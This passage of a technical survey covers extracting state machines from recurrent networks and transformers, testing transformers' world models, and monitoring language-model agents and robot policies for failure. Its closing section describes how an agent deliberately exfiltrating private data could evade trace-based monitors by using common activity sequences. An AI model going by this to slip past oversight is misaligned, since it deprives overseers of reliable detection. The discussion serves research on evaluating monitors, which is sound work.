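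In three of the networks, clusters became cleaner as accuracy rose during training. This makes diagnosis harder, because the networks that most need explaining probably have the least reliable clusters. Diagnosis is harder still with text, because nobody knows the true states or how many there are. Muškardin and colleagues advise against relying on clustering alone where safety is at stake.

Analysts also have to interpret what a state means. They might naturally call State 39 the insult state because DeepSeer lists "stupid" and "idiot" among its typical words, but the network's prediction there was positive 5,046 times out of 44,994, or 11 per cent. A path through three states covers "hypocrisy", "suck it up" and "ignorant of". One analyst might summarise these as "contempt", but the network has no such label, and another analyst could choose a different one.

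Three checks can reduce this dependence on judgement. They test whether the states reproduce the network's predictions, whether changing the suspected word changes the prediction, and whether retraining on data chosen to remove the suspected cause also removes the mistake.

| | Agreement with the network | Changing the suspected word | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeer | 86 to 99.9% on test data | not reported | planned in the example, not done |
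| RNNRepair | compares accuracy only: 89% from the trace features, 92% for the network, on comments | not reported | done, with random controls |
| DeepCover | purity of 93 to 98% | not reported | not done |

Checking whether the machine agrees with the network is easiest but reveals the least about causes, because the machine can predict the right verdict from states that correspond to nothing in the network. Retraining gives much stronger evidence but takes longer. It also needs a control, such as the random insertions, because a repair can work for reasons other than the suspected one.

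Adding the same endings to different sentence beginnings that share a cluster would show directly whether the cluster has merged histories that the network keeps apart. None of the three papers reports this test. In the "quarters" example, it would compare comments that enter State 22 after an insult with those that enter it without one. If the network still processes the two groups differently later on, it has kept information about the insult, even though that information appears lost in the trace.

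## Transformers that predict the next step well but lose track of the state

Researchers have run this kind of test, which adds the same endings to different beginnings, on transformers, the networks behind today's large language models. One transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan almost always proposed a legal turn, but it rarely finished a route after several forced detours. It had learned which turns usually come next without reliably tracking its position.

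### Extraction without a memory vector

A transformer has no hidden state that extraction could divide into regions. At each position, it computes its output anew using attention, which takes weighted averages of vectors computed at all earlier positions. Researchers can instead either query the network and record its outputs, or train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the state from the network's internal activations.

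Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, use L\* to ask the questions and guide its search for counterexamples with the vector from which the transformer's output layer computes its answer. Unlike a hidden state, this vector doesn't develop from the previous one. The network has to compute

δ̂(q₀, x₁x₂…xₙ),

the state that the whole sequence leads to from the start state q₀, in a single pass. If it manages this, the vectors still fall into separate regions for separate states, although nothing in the network moves from region to region.

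Adriaensen and Maene's main training task was state prediction, in which the network outputs the target automaton's current state after every symbol. The target is then a Moore machine whose output is its own state. The networks had one layer and, judging by their dimensions, only about 3,000 weights. Adriaensen and Maene trained three networks per language on sequences of 32 symbols, tested them on sequences of 100, and stopped each extraction after 30 seconds. In the grid languages, the two symbols move a walker left or right along a row of squares with a wall at each end.

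| Language | Accuracy on the last ten positions | Positions before the first mistake (of 101) | Exact target extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| only 1s | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| starts with 1 | 65% | 59 | 2 of 3 |
| grid, two squares | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| grid, three squares | 95% | 77 | 3 of 3 |
| parentheses, depth 1 | 99.6% | 88 | 3 of 3 |
| parentheses, depth 2 | 100% | 45 | 3 of 3 |
| odd number of 1s | 46% | 17 | 2 of 3 |

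Extraction recovered the exact target machine in 19 of 21 runs, but this is weaker evidence about the networks than it seems. For the parity language, two extractions returned the correct two-state machine within a quarter of a second, although the networks did no better than guessing on sequences of length 100. The search for counterexamples had covered only short sequences, where the networks were right.

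The third parity extraction ran out of time and returned a larger machine than the target. Averaged over the three runs, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on 49.6 per cent of the last ten positions, while the target agreed on 45.8 per cent. The extracted machine was the target in the other two runs, so the third must account for the whole difference, with a gap of about 11 percentage points. If that network computed parity but made random errors, the extra states would not help predict its answers on new sequences. The larger machine's better agreement suggests that the network follows some other rule, with errors regular enough for the extra states to capture some of them.

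However, the evidence for this is weak. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that each run used eight test sequences rather than the stated thousand. The 11 points would then correspond to nine predictions out of 80.

A second experiment, which trained the networks only on sequences that belong to the language, gives a much clearer diagnosis. The networks for "only 1s" got none of the last ten positions right, and the extracted machines gave the same outputs as the networks at every one. Each extracted machine was the target machine without its garbage state, the state from which no continuation can be accepted. No valid sequence passes through that state, so the training data contained no examples of it. A door network trained only on lawful logs would have the same gap, because it would never see what follows a breach.

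Sequence accuracy, a common score, can hide this gap. It counts a sequence as rejected as soon as the network classifies one symbol as invalid and ignores the later predictions, so a network with no garbage state can score 100 per cent.

### Two tests on taxi routes

L\* can't feasibly extract a machine from the Manhattan transformers, because it would need about 21 million states, one for each pair of current intersection and destination on a map with 4,580 intersections. But the correct machine is already known, since it is the street map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, could therefore check whether a transformer's behaviour fits that machine without extracting one from the transformer.

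They turned taxi rides into sequences that give the origin, the destination and then a compass direction for each turn, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. They used three training sets: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks.

A network can pass the obvious test, whether its predicted turn is legal, with no information about its position. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. The differences between two boards may not affect which moves are legal until hundreds of moves later.

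Their own tests are based on Myhill–Nerode equivalence, under which two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. Both tests count a continuation as accepted if the transformer gives every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent.

- The compression test takes two histories that end in the same state. It samples 30 continuations that the transformer accepts after the first and checks whether it also accepts them after the second. A single disagreement counts as a failure.
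- The distinction test takes two histories that end in different states. It considers the shortest continuations that are legal after the first history and illegal after the second. Recall is the share of these that the transformer also accepts after the first and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the transformer's own distinctions that are correct.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
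|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first column is rounded, as none of the three is quite perfect. On these figures, the transformers trained on shortest paths split one place into several and also confuse different places. Even so, 97 per cent of the routes the first transformer produced were true shortest paths.

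### Why a detour exposes the confusion

Vafa and colleagues tested whether this matters in use by having each transformer direct trips and, with a fixed probability at each turn, replacing its choice with a random legal one. A route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of trips that each transformer completed legally.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
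|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

After a detour, the driver reaches an ordinary intersection by an unusual route. A transformer that treats all routes to the same location alike can continue as if it had arrived normally. If it treats the unusual route differently, what it learned about the intersection may not apply. If it confuses the intersection with another, it will propose turns that exist only at the other one. Either error can fail the trip, because a single illegal turn is enough.

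In the 1 per cent column, the first transformer completed 69 per cent of trips. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so roughly 68 per cent of trips would have no detour. This suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each transformer's routes. Their algorithm uses real streets wherever it can and adds a false one only when a route would otherwise be impossible. Even for the random-walk transformer, the reconstructed map contains streets that run the wrong way and would have to pass over others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the transformer's error rate, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. Occasional random errors therefore don't fully explain the false streets in the transformer's map.

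The kind of training data probably matters more than the amount. Comparing the random-walk transformer directly with the shortest-path one is unfair, because the first had 91 million routes and the second had 2.9 million. But the traffic version had 31 million routes and the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk transformer, and it did about as badly as the shortest-path one. Two transformers for the board game Othello differed in the same way. The one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression and finished 97 per cent of its games legally when 10 per cent of moves were replaced at random. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and finished 5 per cent. Good players and good drivers avoid most legal moves, so their records contain few of the unusual histories from which a network could learn to merge them.

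The compression score is the less reliable of the two tests. The random-walk transformer fails it for half of all states, yet still copes with detours at every second turn. One reason is the 1 per cent threshold, which means that a turn with a probability of 1.1 per cent after one history and 0.9 per cent after another counts as a failure. In a smaller sample, lowering the threshold to one in 10,000 raised this transformer's score from 0.46 to 0.79. At one in a million, the score was 0.99, but distinction recall had fallen to 0.11.

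Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking for errors. They trained 24 chess transformers with 86 million parameters each and had an adversary play White against them. The adversary plays the legal move after which the transformer gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. All 24 transformers made illegal moves. One trained on ten million random games did so in 97 per cent of games against this adversary, but in only 17 per cent when White instead played the legal moves to which the transformer gave the highest probability.

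They also found that the board positions a probe could read from the activations had no causal role in most of the transformers' predictions. This may explain how a probe could locate the taxi in 91 per cent of cases while the transformer still made navigation errors. A probe can detect information about the state even if the network does not use it to choose its next step.

### Forecasting failure from the target's shape

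All of these tests need a trained network, but for one class of transformers we can predict some failures before training from the automaton the network is supposed to learn. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) study transformers with soft attention that use fixed-precision numbers, look only at earlier positions and receive no separate information about position. They prove that these transformers can recognise exactly the languages of partially ordered DFAs. In such an automaton, a run can stay in a state for any number of symbols but can never return to it after leaving.

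Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give an intuition for why transformers lose track of the state. A transformer stores vectors for every symbol it has read and can't remove any of them. It can therefore tell that an *a* has occurred, or that an *a* occurred before some *b*. But it can't tell, for sequences of every length, whether a *c* has occurred since the last *a*.

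Following the door rule requires answering that question. Its specification goes from "unauthorised" to "authorised" and back, so no transformer of this kind can follow it on all logs. The faulty machine from the first section, which ignores closes, never returns to a state it has left. Such a transformer can implement that machine's rule, so a network trained on door logs could well learn it or something similar.

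Li and Cotterell tested their theorem on five-layer transformers, which they trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and evaluated on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives the best result from 15 runs for some of their languages.

| The string must … | Does the automaton return to a state? | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| begin with b | no | 100% |
| contain an a | no | 100% |
| have no b₀ before the first a and no b₁ after it | no | 100% |
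| have no b₀ before the last a and no b₁ after it | yes | 90.0% |
| end with b | yes | 64.8% |
| contain an a directly followed by b | yes | 62.1% |
| contain an even number of b's | yes | 52.1% |

An LSTM reached 100 per cent on every one of these, so the training data was sufficient.

The third and fourth languages differ only in whether the first or the last a counts. Later symbols can't change which a came first, but each new a becomes the last one, so the "last a" automaton has to move back and forth between states. Li and Cotterell trained transformers to predict the next symbol for these two languages and for an extended version of the "first a" language. The best networks for both "first a" languages predicted an allowed symbol every time. For the "last a" language, the best run reached 98.3 per cent and the average was 73.6. The number of states can't explain the difference, since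 the automata for the extended language and the "last a" language both have three.

If mistakes were independent, a result of 98.3 per cent would mean that only 18 per cent of 100-symbol sequences were free of them. The result therefore looks closer to success than it is, as the taxi transformers' legal turns did. Li and Cotterell also trained a linear probe to identify the automaton's state from the activations. The states were cleanly separated for the two languages the networks had learned but intermixed for the third, where even a nonlinear probe made mistakes.

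The forecast depends on assumptions about the network, including how it does arithmetic. Several of the small transformers that Adriaensen and Maene trained learned targets that do return to earlier states, and those for the two-square grid made no mistakes up to length 100. These transformers received information about position, which the theorem excludes. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), adding floating-point numbers from left to right, as standard implementations do, also lets fixed-precision transformers recognise some languages outside Li and Cotterell's class.

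Transformers can fail even when the target has the right shape. In the same benchmark paper, transformers with 275 million parameters learned partially ordered tasks at the training lengths but failed on longer inputs. Those without position information failed as soon as inputs exceeded the training lengths, while those with it failed at about ten times those lengths.

Henry and colleagues use an automaton's structure to calculate how long the training sequences need to be. Much as in the product construction, they combine the trained transformer and a correct one into a single automaton with a "disagreement" state. This automaton is partially ordered too, so a run can change state at most C times, for some fixed C. If the two transformers disagree on a sequence, deleting every symbol that leaves the state unchanged gives a sequence of at most C symbols on which they still disagree. Two transformers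 that agree on all sequences up to length C therefore agree on all sequences.

With random training sequences, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to N · a(K), where N is the number of sequences, K their maximum length and

a(K) = P(Binomial(K, 1/s) ≥ C)

for an alphabet of s symbols. Take s = 2 and C = 10. At K = 10, a(K) is about 0.001, and at K = 20 it is 0.59. Doubling the length improves the bound as much as using 600 times as many sequences. Someone whose transformer fails on long inputs would do better to add a few longer examples than a great many short ones, provided that the target is partially ordered in the first place.

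### Larger language models

None of this work extracts a complete machine from a large language model. The map reconstruction covers transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but it takes the intersections from the real map. Vafa and colleagues applied their two tests to models as large as GPT-4, using a puzzle in which three people take three seats. A state is the set of seating plans that the clues so far allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when given a full set of clues, but it passed the compression test for only 21 per cent of states, and its distinction recall was 0.56. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters did best on the compression test, passing for 53 per cent of states.

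For newer models, the evidence comes from behaviour alone. The benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts tasks by the algebra of their automata into four levels, which correspond to ways of changing variables in a program:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 |
| Update from the old value | x = x + 5 |
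| Swap | exchange x and y |

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well on the first two levels. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). So the automaton's structure still predicts where models fail, but the boundary between success and failure is at a higher level for these models than in Li and Cotterell's theorem. The door rule is an overwriting task, because each authorisation or close cancels the one before, so these models should handle it.

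The benchmark paper relates the difficulty to sensitivity, the number of steps at which a change would alter the final answer. When a variable is overwritten, only its last assignment matters, and attention can look it up. In a chain of additions every step matters, so one misread step makes the result wrong. Changing the architecture helps, as networks with a recurrent memory solved the third level perfectly, even on inputs 250 times longer than those in training. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi et al., 2026) reports a similar contrast for programs that shuffle variables and print some of the results along the way.

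A transformer can also make up for its missing memory by writing the state down. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a transformer similar to GPT-2 to write out the current state after every step of tasks with 60 states. At each step, it needs only the last state it wrote and the next input. It was almost perfect on long sequences, including in tasks about rearranging five objects, where a transformer without written steps failed.

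To find out how it did this, Zhang and colleagues replaced parts of the activations with those from a different input and checked whether the answer changed. Unlike a probe, this shows which activations the network uses. The decisive activations were in the late layers. In the last of these, Zhang and colleagues could assign 90 per cent of the neurons to particular states. Inputs that led to the same state activated similar neurons, and inputs that led to different states activated different ones, both with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. The taxi transformers failed these same two requirements, although Zhang and colleagues measured them on activations rather than continuations.

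General-purpose models can also write down intermediate states, with mixed success. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), ten models had to follow 1,000 room swaps through each of five documents. When they reasoned in writing, three models got all five documents right, and five got at most one right. Theory suggests that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer of fixed depth can't track such swaps over unlimited lengths without intermediate steps. The same paper points out that a result about arbitrarily long inputs does not establish why a model fails on a particular document.

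## Language-model agents whose failures show in their traces

A language model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop, carries out the tool calls it writes and gives it the results. One task can take dozens of steps, and people without access to the network's weights can examine only the trace of those steps. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds finite-state machines from such traces and uses them to predict which runs will fail. The predictions are often good, but for one well-studied coding agent a few simple statistics predict failure almost as well. The machines also describe the agent's tools and task more than its network.

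### Merging traces into a machine

Suppose a coding agent receives a request, searches the code, edits a file, searches again and executes a test. The construction has four steps:

1. Replace each message with an activity, a label for the kind of message or tool call. The run becomes "user, search, edit, search, execute".
2. Arrange all the runs as a prefix tree, with one state for every distinct beginning. This run has separate states for "user, search" and "user, search, edit, search".
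3. Merge all states reached by the same activity. The two search states become one, so search and edit now form a loop.
4. Delete every transition that occurs only once in all the runs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

The resulting machine has one state per activity plus a start state. Because of the loop, it accepts runs with any number of search-and-edit rounds, although this run had only one. On twelve public datasets, the machines had 7 to 43 states and took at most about a tenth of a second to build. They could follow at least 99.7 per cent of the steps in runs not used to build them.

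This merging rule combines histories that end in the same symbol, even if their futures differ. This works for lawful door logs because an open may follow an authorisation or another open, but never a close or the start of the log. A machine built from enough lawful logs therefore represents the door rule exactly. The method fails for the door network that ignores closes. That network accepts "a c o" and rejects "c o", so "a c" and "c" have different futures. Both end in c, so the construction merges them, and a machine built from the logs this network accepts would wrongly accept "c o".

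### Why observed runs cannot identify the true machine

Traces contain only sequences that the agent produced, including those from failed runs, so they provide no examples of sequences it would not produce. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every regular language from positive examples alone, however many it receives.

To see why, suppose the true language could be any finite set of sequences, or the infinite set a, aa, aaa and so on. A learner shown only "a", again and again, must eventually settle on the language that contains just "a", since that could be the true one. Once it does, we add "aa" until it settles on the language with those two sequences, then add "aaa", and so on. The learner eventually sees every sequence in the infinite set, so that set is the right answer, but it keeps changing its guess and never settles on it. A learner that guessed the infinite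 set early could fail if the true language were finite, because no further example could show that the guess was too large.

L\* escapes this problem because it can run a network on any sequence and see a rejection. Cho and colleagues have only the recorded runs, so they aim for something weaker, a machine that shows which activities directly follow which. If each of its r transitions occurs in a run with probability at least p, and the runs are independent, then

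N ≥ ln(r/δ) / p

runs contain all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 693 runs. The guarantee covers the table of adjacent activities, not the process that generated them.

### How successful and failed runs differ

In SWE-agent, a language model tries to fix reported software bugs. Of the 2,000 runs in the dataset, 1,666 failed. Cho and colleagues built one machine from the successful runs and another from the failed ones. The successful runs use 9 of the 25 states and 16 transitions, while the failed runs use all 25 states and 60 transitions. The overlap between the two sets of transitions is 0.206, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

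The failure machine contains most of the success machine, although the researchers interpret the overlap of 0.206 as two largely disjoint structures. The success machine has 16 transitions and the failure machine has 60, so this overlap means that 13 of the 16 transitions in successful runs also occur in failed runs.

Sample size may explain part of the difference. There are five times as many failed runs as successful ones, and they are 29 steps longer on average, so rare events have many more chances to appear in them. All 16 extra states come from rare variants in how the extraction labelled tool output. Building the failure machine from only 334 randomly chosen failed runs, as many as there are successful runs, would show how much of the difference remains.

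Grouping the failed runs gives a more useful diagnosis. About 44 per cent of them get stuck in loops, averaging 99 steps, and half of these end in the middle of editing. The other 56 per cent average 29 steps, and nearly all submit a wrong solution. An alarm for repetition could help with the first group, but the second needs better checks before submission. On WebArena, a set of web-navigation tasks, successful runs contain more loops than failed ones, so repetition isn't a sign of failure everywhere.

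On the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, by contrast, successful and failed runs produce machines with the same states and transitions. The runs differ only in how often they take each branch at the decision points. Model checking the two machines would therefore give identical answers, so any diagnosis has to use the branch frequencies.

### Surprise as an alarm

Frequencies make it possible to measure how unusual a step is. If activity a followed state q in C(q, a) of the recorded cases, and there are k activities in total, Cho and colleagues estimate its probability as

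P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (C(q) + k),

where C(q) is the number of recorded steps out of q. Adding 1 to each count keeps unseen steps from having a probability of zero. The surprise of a step is −log₂ P(a | q), measured in bits, and the cross-entropy of a run is its average surprise per step.

Suppose there are five activities, and the record contains 95 steps out of the search state: 49 to edit, 24 to execute and 22 to user. An edit has probability 50/100 and a surprise of 1 bit. Executing a test has probability 25/100 and a surprise of 2 bits. Submitting straight after a search, which never occurs in the record, has probability 1/100 and a surprise of 6.6 bits.

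To predict failure, they replay each complete run through the machine and compute the average surprise, the largest surprise and the change in surprise between the two halves of the run. They add features for each state, such as how often the run visits it, how long its messages are and how many contain errors. They then train a classifier on all these features, using labelled runs. The table gives the classifier's AUC on held-out runs, which measures how well it ranks failed runs above successful ones. ATBench runs are labelled "unsafe" or "safe" instead of failed or successful.

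| Dataset | Task | States | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, telecom | customer service | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | web navigation | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | safety benchmark | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | desktop use | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench, airline | customer service | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | coding | 25 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench, retail | customer service | 19 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | desktop use | 27 | 0.774 |
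| SWE-smith | coding | 10 | 0.703 |

For SWE-agent, the comparison figure of 0.720 comes from raw statistics such as the run's length and the frequency of each activity. But a fuller set of statistics, which also measures repetition, scored 0.793, close to the 0.813 for the machine's features when both used the same simple classifier. The test set has only 63 successful runs, so this two-point gap could easily be chance.

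Surprise alone is a poor way to tell failed SWE-agent runs from successful ones. Cho and colleagues prove that if successful and failed runs followed two different tables of transition probabilities, comparing a run's surprise under the two tables would be the best possible test. In practice, this comparison had an AUC of 0.626, probably because an agent stuck in an editing loop repeats very common transitions, which makes its run unsurprising. Transitions also contributed little to DeepCover's error prediction for classifiers.

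### The live monitor and its base rate

To catch failures while a run is still going, Cho and colleagues simulate a monitor that follows each run step by step and raises an alarm when the run repeats itself too much or has visited too few different states. On SWE-agent, the monitor reaches an F1 score of 0.904 and raises the alarm, on average, after 32 per cent of the run. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged runs that fail) and recall (the share of failing runs that get flagged).

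That result is less impressive than it sounds because about 84 per cent of the test runs fail, so flagging every run at the start scores 0.914. Readers can use the reported percentages to calculate how many runs each rule flags. The cycle rate in the last two rows measures repetition.

| Rule | Failed runs flagged, of 337 | Successful runs flagged, of 63 | F1 | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
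| Flag everything | 337 | 63 | 0.914 | start |
| Monitor | 322 | 53 | 0.904 | 32% of the run |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 131 | 6 | 0.553 | 63% |
| Cycle rate above 0.957 | 38 | 0 | 0.203 | 59% |

If the alarm stopped the run, the monitor would save a lot of computation but would also end 53 of the 63 runs that were going to succeed. The strictest rule has by far the worst F1 but is probably the most useful of the four, because it stops 38 runs that were going to fail and none that were going to succeed. The monitor did better on the airline tasks, where its alarms were right 1.27 times as often as random ones, than on the retail tasks, where they were right slightly less often than random ones.

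Ranking runs avoids the base-rate problem, since the AUC doesn't depend on how many runs fail. After a quarter of the run, the machine's features rank SWE-agent runs with an AUC of 0.66, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. Even this result depends on identifying when a quarter of the run has passed, which a live monitor can't do.

### What the machine describes

The machine's state is always the last activity, so it predicts the next step from how often each activity follows another and keeps no memory of anything earlier in the run. Cho and colleagues confirm this by comparing the machine with a table of those frequencies, and the cross-entropies agree to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets. On SWE-agent, using the previous activity rather than ignoring it cuts the average surprise per step from 2.85 to 1.07 bits.

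The tau2-bench runs come from four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One machine built from all their runs can follow every step of each model, but this is limited evidence of a common structure, because a machine that pools all four models' transitions is bound to fit each of them well. A stricter test is to build a machine from one model's runs and replay another model's runs on it. On average, such a machine follows between 96 and 99 per cent of the steps, so the models share most of their transitions.

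The shared structure presumably comes from the tools and the task. A phone company's support system offers the same operations to every model, and an agent has to look up a customer's account before changing it. Cho and colleagues also conclude that the system around the model shapes the machine more than the model does. Failures are more specific to the model. A classifier trained and tested on the same model's runs has an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.786 when it is tested on another model's.

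A machine built from traces can show where runs get stuck, but not what in the network causes this. It is also harder to check than a machine extracted from a recurrent network, where rerunning the network shows whether a predicted failure is real. A path through a trace machine may combine pieces of different runs into one that no agent would ever produce, and nobody can confirm from the traces alone whether the path is real.

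### Merging by risk

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, keep more of the history. They turn the text of each step into one of 16 or 32 learned event types, and train a small recurrent network to estimate from the events so far whether the run will fail. From the same events they build a DFA that helps to explain the warnings. It starts as a prefix tree too, but two states merge only if runs that reach them fail about equally often, and if the same holds after every continuation that both have in the record. With failure rates r₁ and r₂ and counts n₁ and n₂, the condition is

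|r₁ − r₂| ≤ 1.36 · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

For two histories that each occur 100 times, the rates may differ by up to 0.27, and the limit falls to 0.027 if each occurs 10,000 times. This is a statistical version of the "same future" test that compares the risk of failure instead of acceptance.

Huang and colleagues set the alarm so that about 10 per cent of successful runs should trigger it, which avoids the problem with F1. The table shows how well the recurrent network predicts whether a run will eventually fail. The last column averages over all failed runs, counting missed ones as zero.

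| Benchmark | Failed runs caught | Successful runs flagged | Share of run left at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| tau2-bench | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 88% | 11% | 62% |

These alarms are much more useful than the SWE-agent monitor's, but every task in the test set also appears in the training set. The network reads the text of each step, so it may partly be recognising tasks that agents usually fail, rather than detecting signs that this run is going wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

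They also used model checking to test whether agents in the retail tasks followed the shop's rules, such as the rule that an agent may cancel only a pending order. They combined the DFA with an automaton for each of five rules, and confirmed every violation on the original trace before counting it. Of 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of 94 failed runs. In five of the 21 successful runs that broke a rule, the shop's software rejected none of the agent's actions, so its checks were weaker than the written policy.

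One customer wanted to exchange a pair of boots, or return them if an exchange was impossible. In one run, the agent processed a return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. In another, the agent made the exchange first and completed the task. In both runs, the agent broke the same rule by trying an operation that the order's status no longer allowed, but only the first run failed. A monitor trained only on success and failure gets no training signal to flag the second run.

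### A monitor inside a robot's network

Traces record what an agent did, but the network's activations may also show what it was about to do. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a monitor built on the activations of networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. MIND doesn't extract a finite-state machine.

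MIND first trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection. If αᵢ is the strength of direction i and x̂ is the reconstructed vector, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. For OpenVLA, a robot policy with seven billion parameters, the collection has 16,384 directions, called features, and 40 to 50 of them are active at a time.

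Ahmed and colleagues give a feature a name such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next" if the named fact is true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature fires. They count the name as reliable only if this also holds in runs that were not used to choose it. To check that the network uses a feature, they hold it at a high value and watch the robot. For 12 of 14 movements in OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent.

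During a run, MIND records whether each named feature is on, how much of the time it has been on recently, and how often it switches. A linear formula combines these numbers into a risk score, and three high scores in a row trigger the alarm. For three groups of simulated tasks, the table shows the median number of steps from the point where an attempt goes wrong to the alarm. The alternative is a length rule, which raises an alarm when an attempt has lasted longer than 95 per cent of successful ones.

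| Tasks | MIND | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 17 | 49 |
| Object | 28 | 148 |
| Goal | 25 | 69 |

The length rule is slow by design, so beating it mainly shows that MIND does more than measure time. A monitor that used the full activation vectors detected failures about equally well, with AUCs of 1.00, 0.91 and 0.92 against MIND's 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92, so the advantage of the named features is that people can read them.

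Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. A recording of the robot's movements can't show whether the network had the bowl's position wrong or triggered the closing too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while the one for "gripper near bowl" is off, the network did not represent the bowl as within reach, which suggests that it triggered the closing too early.

The explanations are still unreliable. The language model that turns MIND's record into a short diagnosis named the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA attempts. In another policy, π₀.₅, holding a movement feature at a high value pushed the robot in the opposite direction to the one in the feature's name. On a physical robot, the main version of MIND did not detect failures reliably better than chance, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to operators,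 who ended failing attempts after about two seconds, leaving little of each failure to detect.

### Failing a task and misbehaving

Almost all of this evidence concerns agents that fail at their tasks. An agent that deliberately misbehaves, for instance by secretly copying private data, may still complete its task perfectly. The rule violations in the retail tasks are closer to deliberate misbehavior, but they don't show intent, and trying to exchange an item on an order that has already changed looks like an ordinary mistake.

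ATBench is the only dataset in the failure-prediction table with safety labels, so how its runs were generated matters when interpreting its AUC of 0.894. All 1,000 runs are synthetic, and 497 are unsafe (Li, Luo and colleagues, *ATBench*, 2026). For each run, a planning program chose a risk, a set of tools and whether the run should end safely, and a language model then wrote the run to fit. The risks are malicious users, hidden instructions, false information, compromised tools and the agent's own errors. There is no category for an agent that knowingly deceives the people it works for.

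The result therefore shows that the classifier can tell scripted unsafe runs from scripted safe ones, most of them about agents that are tricked, misused or mistaken. The classifier may have learned quirks of how the runs were generated. With a simpler classifier, features based only on the sequence of activities reached an AUC of about 0.70 on ATBench, so much of the performance above that level may come from details such as message length, which the generating model could have varied unintentionally. Li and colleagues found that training a language model on similar synthetic runs raised its accuracy in judging the safety of real ones from 81.0 to 87.6 per cent. But that model read the full text, so the finding doesn't show that patterns of activities learned from synthetic runs would also apply to real ones.

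Deliberate misbehaviour could also be hard to detect from an agent's activities. An agent that copies private data may use the same "search, read, send" sequence as one that answers a customer, and differ in what it sends and to whom. Each transition would be common, so the surprise would be low. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial run can pass through their machine if it keeps to the usual pairs of activities. A fair test would need runs in which an agent completes its task but knowingly breaks a rule, paired with honest runs that use the same tools in the same order.
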